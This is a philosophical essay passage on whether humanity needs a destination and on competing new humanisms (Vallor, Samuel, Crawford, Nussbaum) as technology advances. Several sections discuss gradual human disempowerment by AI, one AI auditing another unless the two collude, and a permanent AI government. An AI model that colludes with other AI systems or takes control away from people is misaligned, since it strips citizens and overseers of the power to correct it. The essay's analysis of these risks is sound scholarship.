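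The moral case is stronger than the legal one. Mill wrote that a choice stops being a matter of personal liberty once it creates "a definite risk of damage" to other people. The harm principle therefore protects a woman who risks her own health with an implant, but not a company that puts strangers in danger. The companies could reply that the danger isn't definite, or that their products will save more lives than they threaten. Both replies need evidence, and the companies' own executives have supplied much of the evidence for the other side.

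It would be strange for a single judge in San Francisco to decide this for the world. But the judge would at least hear both sides in public and give reasons, and most people don't get that much when a company decides to train a new model.

The companies are also in much the same position as Ana and Ben. Some of their chief executives have said they would support slowing down, according to Swenson, but any company that slows down alone may fall behind. A court order binding all five would remove that problem among them. It wouldn't bind developers in China, which would require an agreement between governments that no Californian judge can order.

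## Whether humanity needs a destination

People who want technology to serve humanity's future have to decide whether they are aiming at a particular future. Some thinkers believe history has a goal that it ought to reach. Others think we know too little to choose a future now, and should first reach a safe position from which to choose well. Still others deny that humanity needs a destination and want many ways of life to stay open.

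### Teilhard's Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit palaeontologist, argued in *The Phenomenon of Man* that history has a destination. He finished the book in 1940, but his superiors in the Church wouldn't let him publish it, and it came out only after his death in 1955. Julian Huxley, who believed in a human destiny but not in God, wrote the introduction to the English edition.

Teilhard argues that consciousness grows as living things become more complex, from bacteria through fish and apes to humans, who know that they are conscious. Other animals split into new species as they spread, but humans spread over a round planet until they met one another, so their peoples mixed and their ideas formed a shared layer of thought that he calls the noosphere. He expects human minds to keep drawing together until they unite in a final centre, the Omega Point. He thinks they will keep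 their separate identities, because love makes people more themselves, as happens in a good marriage. He identifies Omega with Christ, who already exists and attracts the world towards himself.

Evolution doesn't reliably lead to complexity, though. Tapeworms, for example, have no guts, but their ancestors did. Even a reliable trend wouldn't be a purpose, and the same objection applies to Verdon's appeal to thermodynamics and Sutton's appeal to the history of the universe. Teilhard can answer that God intends the trend, but then his argument depends on his faith, and the fossil evidence adds little to it.

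He also argues that people can see ahead, and would stop working for progress if they were sure that everything would end in total death. This seems too strong. People have long known that the sun will eventually make the earth uninhabitable, yet they still take on long-term work such as planting orchards.

Another danger of a known destination is that it lets people rank one another by how much they help to reach it. In the same book, Teilhard called for "a nobly human form of eugenics".

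In *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (National Catholic Reporter, 2026), the theologian Ilia Delio uses Teilhard to criticise Pope Leo's encyclical. Leo writes that our duty is to "remain profoundly human". Delio thinks "remain" treats humanity as finished, and would rather ask what humanity is becoming. She distinguishes transhumanism, in which people use technology to escape the individual body, from Teilhard's "ultrahumanism", in which they use it to deepen a shared consciousness. She suggests that people who turn to chatbots for advice, and even love, are looking in a machine for the God the Church taught them to seek outside themselves.

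Delio is a little unfair to Leo, who also teaches that God calls people to go beyond themselves. But she is right to ask how to make sure that people grow in love through technology and not merely in complexity. We can ask this without believing that history ends in Omega. By her standard, a family who use their phones to keep a lonely grandfather company are doing well, unlike a family who ignore him for their phones.

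Delio adds that Teilhard knew the same convergence could produce totalitarianism if it had no centre of love. That is a reason to pursue convergence slowly, since people who believe they are approaching the end of history are unlikely to notice if love is missing from it.

### Postponing the choice

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity should make itself safe before choosing its future. In *The Precipice* (2020), he calls the period between these steps the long reflection, an idea that his colleague William MacAskill has also defended. Most people would get on with their lives, while anyone who wished could help work out what kind of future would be best. Humanity would need to be fairly confident of its broad aim before taking any irreversible step, but it wouldn't need to answer every question in ethics.

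Ord gives redesigning humanity as one example of such a step. He allows that the best future might involve perfecting human biology, or letting people take on many new forms. But if we changed our nature too soon, we might lose what is most valuable about humanity before we understood it. If we split into many forms, we might no longer be able to decide anything together.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the long reflection is a terrible idea, because somebody would have to stop everyone who didn't want to wait. A government strong enough to prevent people from editing their children, or leaving for another star, might never give up its power, and so might close off the options it was supposed to preserve.

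MacAskill has since asked what a good starting position would look like. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), which opens a series of essays on the subject, argues that making the future good deserves about as much attention as making sure there is one. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* illustrates why with an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, will achieve only 10% of the value of the best future open to it.

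| | Chance of surviving | Value if we survive | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Survival made certain | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| A slightly better future | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| The best future | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Making survival certain gains 2 points, while making the future as good as possible gains 72. MacAskill admits that it is far less clear how anyone could achieve the second goal, and calls this the strongest argument against his view.

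The figure of 10% is only an illustration, but MacAskill does think that most futures we would call good fall far short of the best. A society could be rich, free and happy and still keep billions of animals in misery. He suggests that the value of a future may depend on many things at once, so that failing badly at one of them spoils the rest. A society that achieved 80% on each of ten things would have only 11% of the possible value if we multiplied the results, but 80% if we averaged them. How far it falls short therefore depends on whether value really works like multiplication, and it's hard to see how anyone could find out.

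William MacAskill wants people to aim for "viatopia", a temporary state of society from which they could guide themselves to a nearly ideal future, rather than for a detailed picture of the best future now. In an essay that the research group Forethought published in January 2026, he describes viatopia as a society with little risk of catastrophe, where many moral views can flourish and people make the biggest decisions carefully.

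A Catholic and a transhumanist could both want this, since each could hope to persuade the other once they got there. But MacAskill assumes that there is a best future to find. Anyone who agrees with Sharon Street that values depend on valuers may doubt this. His scale could also give strange results. If the best future contained trillions of blissful machine minds, a world of 10 billion contented people might score close to zero, though none of them would feel that anything was missing.

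### Doing without a destination

In *From the Other Shore*, written after the failed revolutions of 1848, the Russian writer Alexander Herzen called an infinitely distant goal a trap. He asked whether the living existed only to hold up a floor for later generations to dance on. Children grow up, but he denied that growing up is the purpose of childhood.

Isaiah Berlin distrusted the idea of a final goal for humanity because he thought real goods conflict. A judge can't always be both just and merciful, he argued, and a woman can't live both as a hermit and as the mother of six children. If he was right, any destination humanity chose would leave out some good ways of living.

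In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick listed people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asked whether one kind of society could be best for all of them. He thought not, so he proposed a framework in which people could found whatever communities they liked and would be free to leave them. Under this framework, some communities might forbid every enhancement while others tried them all.

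This framework fits secular humanism better than Omega or a nearly ideal future does, because it leaves people to direct their own lives. Max More was right that people can recognise an improvement without an idea of perfection. But people may care about the future in ways that the framework does nothing to protect.

### Working for people who aren't born yet

Samuel Scheffler's argument in *Death and the Afterlife* rests on two thought experiments. In one, you will live to a normal age, but an asteroid will destroy the earth 30 days after your death. Scheffler expects that knowing this would upset you badly and make much of what you do seem pointless.

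You might be upset only because your children and friends would die young. So Scheffler borrows a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. He thinks people would still lose heart. A cancer researcher would have little reason to carry on, and even reading or listening to music might seem less worthwhile. Yet we already know that everyone now alive will die, and most of us cope with that. Scheffler concludes that in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

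The philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt replied to him in the same book. Frankfurt argues that music and friendship would be as good as ever in a world without children. Wolf thinks the last people might recover from their despair and find meaning in looking after each other. Frankfurt is probably right about music and friendship, but neither reply gives the cancer researcher much reason to continue working.

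Scheffler's argument gives us a reason to want humanity to continue, but not a reason to want it to reach a particular destination. The researcher needs people who will finish her work and patients who will benefit from it, which doesn't require history to have a final goal.

### What people say about extinction

Scheffler's claim is partly about psychology, so survey experiments are relevant to it. But researchers have to separate two meanings of "extinction", which Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, calls going extinct and being extinct. Someone who calls extinction bad may be thinking only of the deaths, which in a nuclear war, for example, would be terrible whether or not anybody survived.

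Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tried to separate the two with a question adapted from Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Anyone who chose the latter thought extinction was uniquely bad. Other participants read versions in which the victims were zebras, or in which the catastrophe left people unable to have children. The study had 1,251 British and 855 American participants.

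| Version | British who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who did |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people infertile | 47% | 29% |
| Kills people, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Kills people, and survivors' descendants would reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The infertility version is the closest to Scheffler's. If our projects depend on having successors, losing all of them should be much worse than losing most of them, yet fewer than half of either group thought so. Among the Americans, that share was higher than in the basic version, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Scheffler could answer that people filling in a survey don't have time to imagine how such a life would feel. The results for utopia also help MacAskill, because they suggest that people care how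 good the future would be as well as whether there is one.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China. About 69% of Americans in the first study said it would be bad if humans went extinct within a century, and 7% said it would be good. The figures for the Chinese participants were 70% and 9%. On average, people thought extinction would be bad even if nobody suffered.

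But when 251 Americans ranked eight social problems, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The typical American in the first study put the risk of extinction this century at 5%, and said it would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to become society's top priority.

The researchers tried to change people's minds by asking half of a group of 1,000 Americans to first consider a risk of everyone dying in a city of a million people. For that half, the extinction risk they thought would justify top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no more priority over other problems than the rest did. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes' training in weighing outcomes by their probability didn't change people's priorities either. So most people want humanity to go on, but they don't seem to reach that view by multiplying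 probabilities and lives, as MacAskill's argument requires.

People may care about humanity's continuity for its own sake. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman and colleagues report that people preferred a humanity of 1 million living at a time for 300,000 years to one of 1 billion at a time for 300 years, even though the total number of people and their happiness were the same in both. Scheffler would predict this preference, because many more people live close to the end in the shorter history. But some participants may have just liked the idea of a less crowded planet.

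### Would artificial heirs do?

Scheffler's infertile world could also contain conscious robots who speak our languages and would outlive the last human. Their presence would help some people a good deal. A mathematician could leave them an unfinished proof, and a historian could hope for readers. The cancer researcher couldn't leave them anything useful, because they don't get cancer. A novelist who writes about jealousy would want them to feel it, or at least to care about creatures who once did. A woman who had longed for grandchildren might find no comfort in the robots.

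Whether artificial heirs would be acceptable therefore depends on what we hope to pass on, whether they would want it, and whether they could feel anything. It also matters how they came to inherit. They would be doing us a kindness if they looked after what we left when we died out, but not if they drove us out to get it, even if they then improved it.

Many people would doubt that the robots felt anything. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Ali Ladak and Lucius Caviola in which participants read about a "digital human" with exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as a biological one. They judged it only about half as sentient. Some people evidently can't accept that a machine feels, even when a researcher tells them to assume it does, so they would probably find such heirs less consoling than Faggella does.

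Americans also dislike the idea of machines taking over while people are still here. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 69% of those surveyed in 2023 supported banning sentient AI. In November 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about the hopeful futures that AI companies describe. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 67% had a negative view of an AI-run future, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. Only 20% welcomed a world without work.

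These opinions may change, since few people have thought about such a future for long. They are also about living under machines, whereas a successionist like Derek Shiller is more interested in who comes after us. A better survey would compare human extinction that leaves no successors with human extinction after which conscious machines carry on, and would vary whether people had agreed to it.

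Voters may not act on these opinions, either. In a mid-2026 survey of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

### Small steps that nobody chose

People can lose their options without anybody deciding to take them away, which is a problem for those who do without a destination. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests partly because they couldn't run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If machines take over more of these roles, the people who run companies and governments will have less reason to care what everyone else wants.

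Suppose a city lets an AI draft its budget because the drafts are better than the treasurer's. At first councillors check every line, but after a few years they check only the totals. When the treasurer retires, they don't replace her. By then the biggest taxpayers are firms with hardly any staff, which lobby for power lines and don't need parks. Residents can still vote, but nobody they could elect understands the budget well enough to change it. Each step was sensible, but the residents now have something close to an AI government that they never voted for.

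Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence to AI even if no AI is hostile and there is no single breakthrough. Losses in one area could speed up losses in another, since a company that no longer needs workers can still pay people to lobby the government. They want societies to limit the growth of AI's influence and find ways to strengthen people's, which they say would take international coordination and much new research.

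*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts like its own assume AI will go on improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption could be wrong, because people who lose their jobs might strike or elect a government that closes the data centres. In the Blue Rose poll, 58% of respondents said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. But a strike works only while employers still need the strikers, so people would have to act early, when most of them had lost very little.

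Someone who wants an open future therefore can't let everyone do as they like. Nozick partly recognized this. His framework lets a community try to persuade everyone to join it, but not force them, and he accepted that somebody would have to stop anyone who tried force. He also worried about children, who need to learn that there are other ways to live. With genetic or neural technology, a community could go further than any sect has and make children who would be free to leave but never want to. An open society would have to forbid that, even though the ban would interfere with how parents live.

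It would also need rules for whoever moves first. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill lists space governance as something to work on. A company that sent self-copying machines to other stars might decide how people could use much of the galaxy before anyone else had discussed it.

These rules do close off options, since they don't let citizens choose permanent rule by a machine. Mill ruled out selling oneself into slavery for the same reason, that the choice would give up the freedom to make later ones.

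### How much time is there?

On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. By this he means an artificial general intelligence that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. If such a system arrives by then, nobody will have finished a long reflection first.

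Other forecasters expect a longer wait. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that a panel of experts and successful forecasters, surveyed in spring 2026, gave a median date of 2050. But they were predicting something harder, a system that outdoes top experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of a human. The recent record also supports the faster forecasts. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that expert forecasters and the public had underestimated progress, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. The advances those leaders expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months.

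Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), also expect AI to improve quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change, which is usually slowly. A hospital can buy a new system in a week but take years to reorganise its wards around it. So Legg could be right about how quickly AI will improve even if its effects arrive slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues expect.

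In that case societies would have longer to respond than Legg's date suggests. They might still waste the time, since the city in the example lost control of its budget slowly and could have stopped at any point. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. MacAskill hopes that AI will help people deliberate, but deciding what future is worth having is a highly open-ended task. People may have to do most of that thinking themselves, and in the meantime they could put an expiry date on every decision they hand to a machine.

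## Proposals for a new humanism

Shannon Vallor and Sigal Samuel think the humanism inherited from the Enlightenment can't guide people through this century, and each proposes a replacement. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, thinks people have lost too much of their old faith in progress and wants to revive it in a bolder form. All three want technology to serve human beings, but they disagree about how much human life should change and whether other creatures matter for their own sake.

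### Vallor: survival and repair

Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, argues in her book *The AI Mirror* (2024) that AI systems reflect the past because engineers train them on what people have already written and done. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she recalls asking the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, self-reflection or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She fears that people who call AI superhuman will lose sight of what they value about being human.

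Her question is a good one, because a machine could outdo every mathematician without caring about anybody. But Bengio was warning that people could lose control of AI, which could happen even if the machines felt nothing.

Vallor set out her alternative in Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), an interview with Samuel. She rejects the older humanists' ideal of a rational individual who needs nobody, which she considers unattainable and undesirable. She also rejects what she calls the naive version of humanism, which holds that there is a blueprint for a human being and that technology takes us away from it. She says people have always changed themselves with language, tools and buildings.

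Vallor draws here on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who lectured on technology in 1933. Ortega argued that a person, unlike a stone, has to imagine a life and then make it. He called this "autofabrication", or self-making. Pico had said something similar, but Ortega included tools in his account. He thought people invent things to live well, not only to stay alive. A family could survive the winter in one warm room, for example, but they heat the whole house. For Vallor, self-making includes keeping commitments as well as changing how one lives, and she says that, as far as we know, no other creature has to decide each morning which to do.

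Vallor therefore can't object to an enhancement just because it changes people. She criticizes transhumanists for offering a perfect future as a distraction from present troubles, much as preachers once told the poor to wait for heaven. She thinks morality grows out of the life we share as social animals who can be hurt and need one another's care. She wants people to put the survival of that life first and repair the communities, institutions and ecosystems it depends on.

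Samuel asked whether this was enough, since people long for a story about overcoming suffering and making things better than ever. Vallor replied that "survival is a positive future" for a being under threat, and that people who are free from fear will find their own ways to go beyond themselves.

Her first reply is better than it may sound. The eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared in 1980, only removed an old harm, but few achievements have given people more reason for pride. The second reply is less certain. Ortega himself worried about a crisis of desire, in which people, like someone newly rich who can buy anything, don't know what to want and so copy other people's wishes. Secure people would have time to imagine better lives, but they might spend it wanting whatever advertisers suggested.

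It's also unclear where repair should stop. Suppose doctors repair a woman's heart at 70, her joints at 80 and her arteries at 90, and keep making repairs until she is 150. None of the operations was an enhancement, but together they have extended her life well past the longest on record. Someone with a blueprint could say when to stop, but Vallor has given up the blueprint. She could only ask whether the woman still valued her life and the people in it, which a transhumanist would also ask.

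Samuel also had a political worry. Some rich technologists want to escape democratic control, and she thought that humanists who paused their philosophising about the future would be leaving it to them. Vallor answered that she only wants to pause the kind of philosophy that skips over present needs, and that authoritarians have often used utopias. That is fair, but some decisions about the distant future have to be made now. Lawmakers can't wait until everyone has a decent home before deciding whether to allow heritable gene editing.

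### Samuel: more kinds of acceptable life

Samuel outlined her own humanism in her Vox essay about the successionists' symposium. She would give up four ideas. The first is that humanity has a cosmic purpose, which would let someone treat us as a means to spreading intelligence. The second is human perfectibility, which Condorcet believed in. The third is that species should be ranked. The fourth is that we should maximise a single objective good, as Derek Shiller tries to do when he compares us with happier machines.

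In their place, she wants technology that widens the range of acceptable lives. She wants people to choose it democratically, with rights for minorities, and to introduce it in small, reversible steps. Automatic captions do well by these standards because a deaf student can use them to follow an ordinary lecture and can turn them off. But if a university then dismissed its sign-language interpreters, students who preferred to sign would have fewer options.

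Minority rights matter because a majority can lawfully make a way of life impossible. In 1957, Parliament let the city of Liverpool flood the Welsh village of Capel Celyn for a reservoir to increase the city's water supply, although almost every Welsh MP opposed it. The villagers lost their homes, chapel and school.

Samuel's pluralism assumes liberal values. Someone who believes there is one right way to live won't see a wider range of acceptable lives as progress. Somebody also has to judge which lives are "acceptable."

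The assumption causes the most trouble where a minority limits its own children. In 1972, the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. The ruling protected a minority's way of life, but it also left those children with fewer lives to choose from. Samuel can't fully protect both the community's way of life and the children's choices. She could say that a community may live as it likes as long as its children learn enough to leave. I think that is the right answer, but it is a liberal one, and many devout parents would reject it. She can defend it without reviving a single objective good, since believing that it is wrong to trap a child doesn't require believing that all goods add up to one total.

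Her preference for small, reversible steps treats two separate criteria as one, and when they conflict, reversibility matters more. An engineer who puts a powerful model's files on the internet has taken a small step, but nobody can recall the copies. Moving everyone in a country to a four-day week would be a big step that the country could reverse.

Creating conscious AI is the hardest case, because companies could do it through a series of seemingly small steps, and nobody might know which model was the first to feel anything. By the time people realized, going back could mean deleting someone. Samuel can't set this problem aside, because she told Vallor that she could feel excited about a future with many kinds of mind, including conscious AIs. She needs a stricter rule for changes that nobody can undo. Sweden, for example, amends its constitution only if parliament approves the change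 twice, with a general election in between. For conscious AI, voters would also need some evidence about which machines can feel.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from diseases of old age, and a cure that arrives a year late can't save them. That is a reason to test drugs against ageing quickly, on volunteers who can stop taking them, but not to hurry conscious AI, because a mind that nobody creates loses nothing by the delay.

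### Crawford: agency and progress

Crawford founded the Roots of Progress Institute and calls his philosophy techno-humanism. The institute's *Techno-Humanist Manifesto* argues that science, technology and industry are good only because they help people flourish.

In Roots of Progress' *The Surrender of the Gods, part 1*, Crawford describes the history of progress as a history of growing agency, meaning people's power to choose their lives and shape their surroundings. He writes that hunter-gatherers ate what they could find, had little choice of work, home or company, and could only react when the climate changed. In the twentieth century, by contrast, scientists worked out that the chemicals thinning the ozone layer could cause skin cancer, and governments phased them out. Crawford concludes that although the world changes ever faster, people get better at coping with change.

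In Roots of Progress' *The Unlimited Horizon, part 2*, Crawford hopes that people will cure ageing, raise the average person to what is now the 99th percentile in traits such as intelligence and memory, and eventually merge with their machines. He complains that stopping climate change, preventing pandemics and relieving poverty would only "raise the floor", and he thinks people who want sustainability mistakenly treat a fixed world as an ideal. Vallor's priorities are close to the goals Crawford finds too modest. Both agree, however, that there is no final utopia to reach. Crawford prefers the writer Kevin Kelly's word "protopia", which means a world that keeps getting a little better.

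Crawford accepts that technology causes harm, and thinks that preventing and repairing harm is part of progress. But his examples are mostly harms that people repaired rather than prevented. In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, he recounts that a medical journal warned about car exhaust in 1923, and that catalytic converters became standard on new American cars by 1975. He would want people to investigate at the first hint of trouble, which would have saved some of those 52 years. Even so late, cleaner air helped everyone who breathed it afterwards, but if a company had created a million suffering minds, a better design 50 years later would do nothing for them.

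People who want less change have another reason to worry. Crawford promises a future with "room for every individual preference, aesthetic and lifestyle", but also one that "will not slow down". Pauling and Phillips argue in *Steel-Manning the Amish* that the Amish understand the need to protect "domains of embodied human agency". Amish churches decide together which technologies to allow, and some families share a telephone in a roadside hut instead of having one at home. An Amish farmer has fewer options than his neighbours but more say in how his community changes, so counting options would be a poor measure of his agency. His neighbours' growth can also take options away from him, as in Pennsylvania, where rising land prices have pushed many Amish men out of farming.

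Crawford tells people who feel adrift among so many choices that greater choice brings greater responsibility, and he says parents, teachers and moralists should offer better guidance. Guidance might help a woman who can't pick between forty careers, but not the farmer, who knows what he wants and can no longer afford it. If agency is what matters, the farmer's agency should count too, so a consistent techno-humanist would sometimes have to compensate people like him or slow down. The Consilience Project objects to measuring progress mainly by economic and military growth. Crawford could answer that he cares about agency instead, but agency is much harder to measure.

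Crawford (2025), in *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, expects people to become something like a board of directors for the world, setting goals while AIs do the work. He argues that other machines can help people follow what these AIs are doing, in response to the fear that people will gradually lose power because they can't. One AI can audit another, he says, if the two are different enough not to collude. He admits that none of this is automatic. For example, students who use ChatGPT without guidance learn less because it tends to do the work for them.

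But a real board can dismiss a chief executive only if it can tell good work from bad and find a replacement. Crawford's demand for a variety of models would help with both. It would help less if the models had the same faults because companies trained them on much the same data.

Crawford disagrees most sharply with Vallor and Samuel about animals. In *Chapter 3, Ode to Man*, he writes of reverence for humans that "no entity in the universe deserves it more". In Roots of Progress' *The Surrender of the Gods, part 2*, he argues that animals' welfare matters only because we feel sympathy for them, and that only this view should be called humanism. He reasons that nature has no interests of its own, because what helps the zebra harms the lion. This works against valuing "nature" as a single thing, but not against caring about individual animals, since two animals, like two neighbours, can have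 conflicting interests and both still matter. Sympathy is also a poor guide, since by Crawford's own account people care more about dolphins than about shrimp. On his view, a conscious robot with an appealing face could matter more than an equally miserable program in a data centre.

### The capabilities approach as a standard

Samuel needs a way to decide which lives are acceptable, and Crawford needs a measure of agency that would register the farmer's loss. The capabilities approach, which the economist Amartya Sen proposed in a 1979 lecture, could help them both. Sen argued that we should judge how well people are doing by what they are really able to do and be, rather than by their income or how satisfied they feel. A woman who uses a wheelchair may earn as much as her neighbour and still be unable to get into the library. A very poor man may feel satisfied because he has taught himself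 to want little. Sen also separates being able to do something from doing it. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but could choose to eat.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned this into a list of ten central capabilities, including living a life of normal length, being healthy, thinking and imagining freely, forming friendships, playing, and having some control over one's political and material surroundings. She thinks that governments should bring everyone up to a threshold in each, and that plenty of one can't make up for too little of another, so good meals don't compensate a prisoner for being unable to vote. Sen has declined to fix a list, because he thinks people should work out their priorities in public debate. In *Justice for Animals* (2023), Nussbaum argues that other sentient animals should also be able to live the kind of life characteristic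 of them.

To see how this could rank two technologies, suppose a health service can buy one of two implants for patients who can't speak. Implant A would let them speak at 70 words a minute, but its maker would record everything they said and could switch the device off. Implant B would let them speak at 50 words a minute and control the device themselves. If 40 words a minute is enough for conversation, both implants meet that threshold, but B ranks higher, despite being slower, because it leaves patients in charge of their own speech.

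Now suppose A works for 90 of the patients and B for only 60.

| Implant | Patients who can converse | Patients who can converse and control the device |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 60 |

The approach no longer yields a clear ranking, because Nussbaum has no way to weigh conversation against control. She would say that the health service wrongs somebody whichever implant it buys, and that the government should try to remove the need to choose, perhaps by forbidding A's maker to keep recordings. Sen would want the patients and the public to discuss the choice. This is less tidy than adding up welfare, but it lets everyone see what they would be giving up.

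The approach also explains why people who refuse enhancement may need help. Sen borrows an example from Adam Smith, who noticed that a labourer in eighteenth-century England would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the ancient Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. As a society gets richer, people need more goods to do the same things. If most offices expected implants, a worker without one would need more legal protection just to keep her ability to earn a living.

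Nussbaum's standard isn't neutral between ways of life, but it leaves people more freedom than it might seem to. An Amish adult who could own a telephone and chooses not to has lost none of the capabilities on Nussbaum's list. The standard fits new kinds of being less well. Nussbaum can learn what a good life is for an elephant by watching elephants, but a conscious AI would have no counterparts in the wild to observe, and its makers would have chosen what it wanted. If they had built it to enjoy obeying, it might seem to flourish as a servant. Anyone who applied the standard to machines would therefore also have to judge the desires their makers chose to give them.

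### The three cases

Vallor, Samuel and Crawford would all let the paralysed woman have her speech implant, but they would treat the office workers differently. Given Vallor's priorities, surgeons should first help people who can't speak, and someone should ask why the office needs everyone to write faster. Samuel could accept a trial if surgeons were able to remove the devices safely and workers who refused kept their jobs. Crawford would be the keenest on the office implants, since he sees merging with machines as the logical next step. He should count a job lost through refusal as a loss of agency, but his promise of room for every lifestyle doesn't protect a worker who refuses. Nussbaum's approach would protect that worker, because her list of capabilities includes being able to seek work on equal terms.

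Crawford would be the most supportive of the couple choosing an embryo. He might complain only that the method is slow, since choosing among six embryos would gain them about 5 IQ points at most, and the 99th percentile is about 135, or 35 points above average. Vallor has more reason to object, because geneticists build these scores largely from data on how far people went in school, so parents who follow them are choosing by a past idea of a good mind. For Samuel, much depends on scale. One couple's choice hardly narrows the range of lives, but if every clinic used the same score, parents might feel pressure to want the same sort of child, and voters could reasonably restrict the rankings. On Nussbaum's approach, any of the six healthy embryos could grow into someone above every threshold, so the couple have no reason of justice to choose the one the clinic ranks as cleverest.

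The AI government is a hard case for Vallor because a wise and kind machine might keep the peace and look after the climate better than voters do. If survival came before everything else, she ought to accept its rule. She can refuse because the way of life she wants to preserve includes deciding how to live, but then she is defending more than survival. Samuel would refuse any permanent handover, even if 90% of citizens voted for it, because nobody could reverse it. Crawford, who would delegate the most, could let an AI run every ministry as long as people could dismiss it, though that power would mean little once they could no longer judge its work.

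Nussbaum has the most direct reason to refuse a permanent AI ruler. Taking part in political choices is one of her central capabilities, and citizens' comfort and good health can't make up for losing it. She includes it because she thinks people with dignity shape their own lives, unlike herd animals that others push around. This may not persuade a citizen who never votes. But human government leaves him free never to vote, while a permanent AI ruler would prevent his neighbour from voting even if she wanted to.
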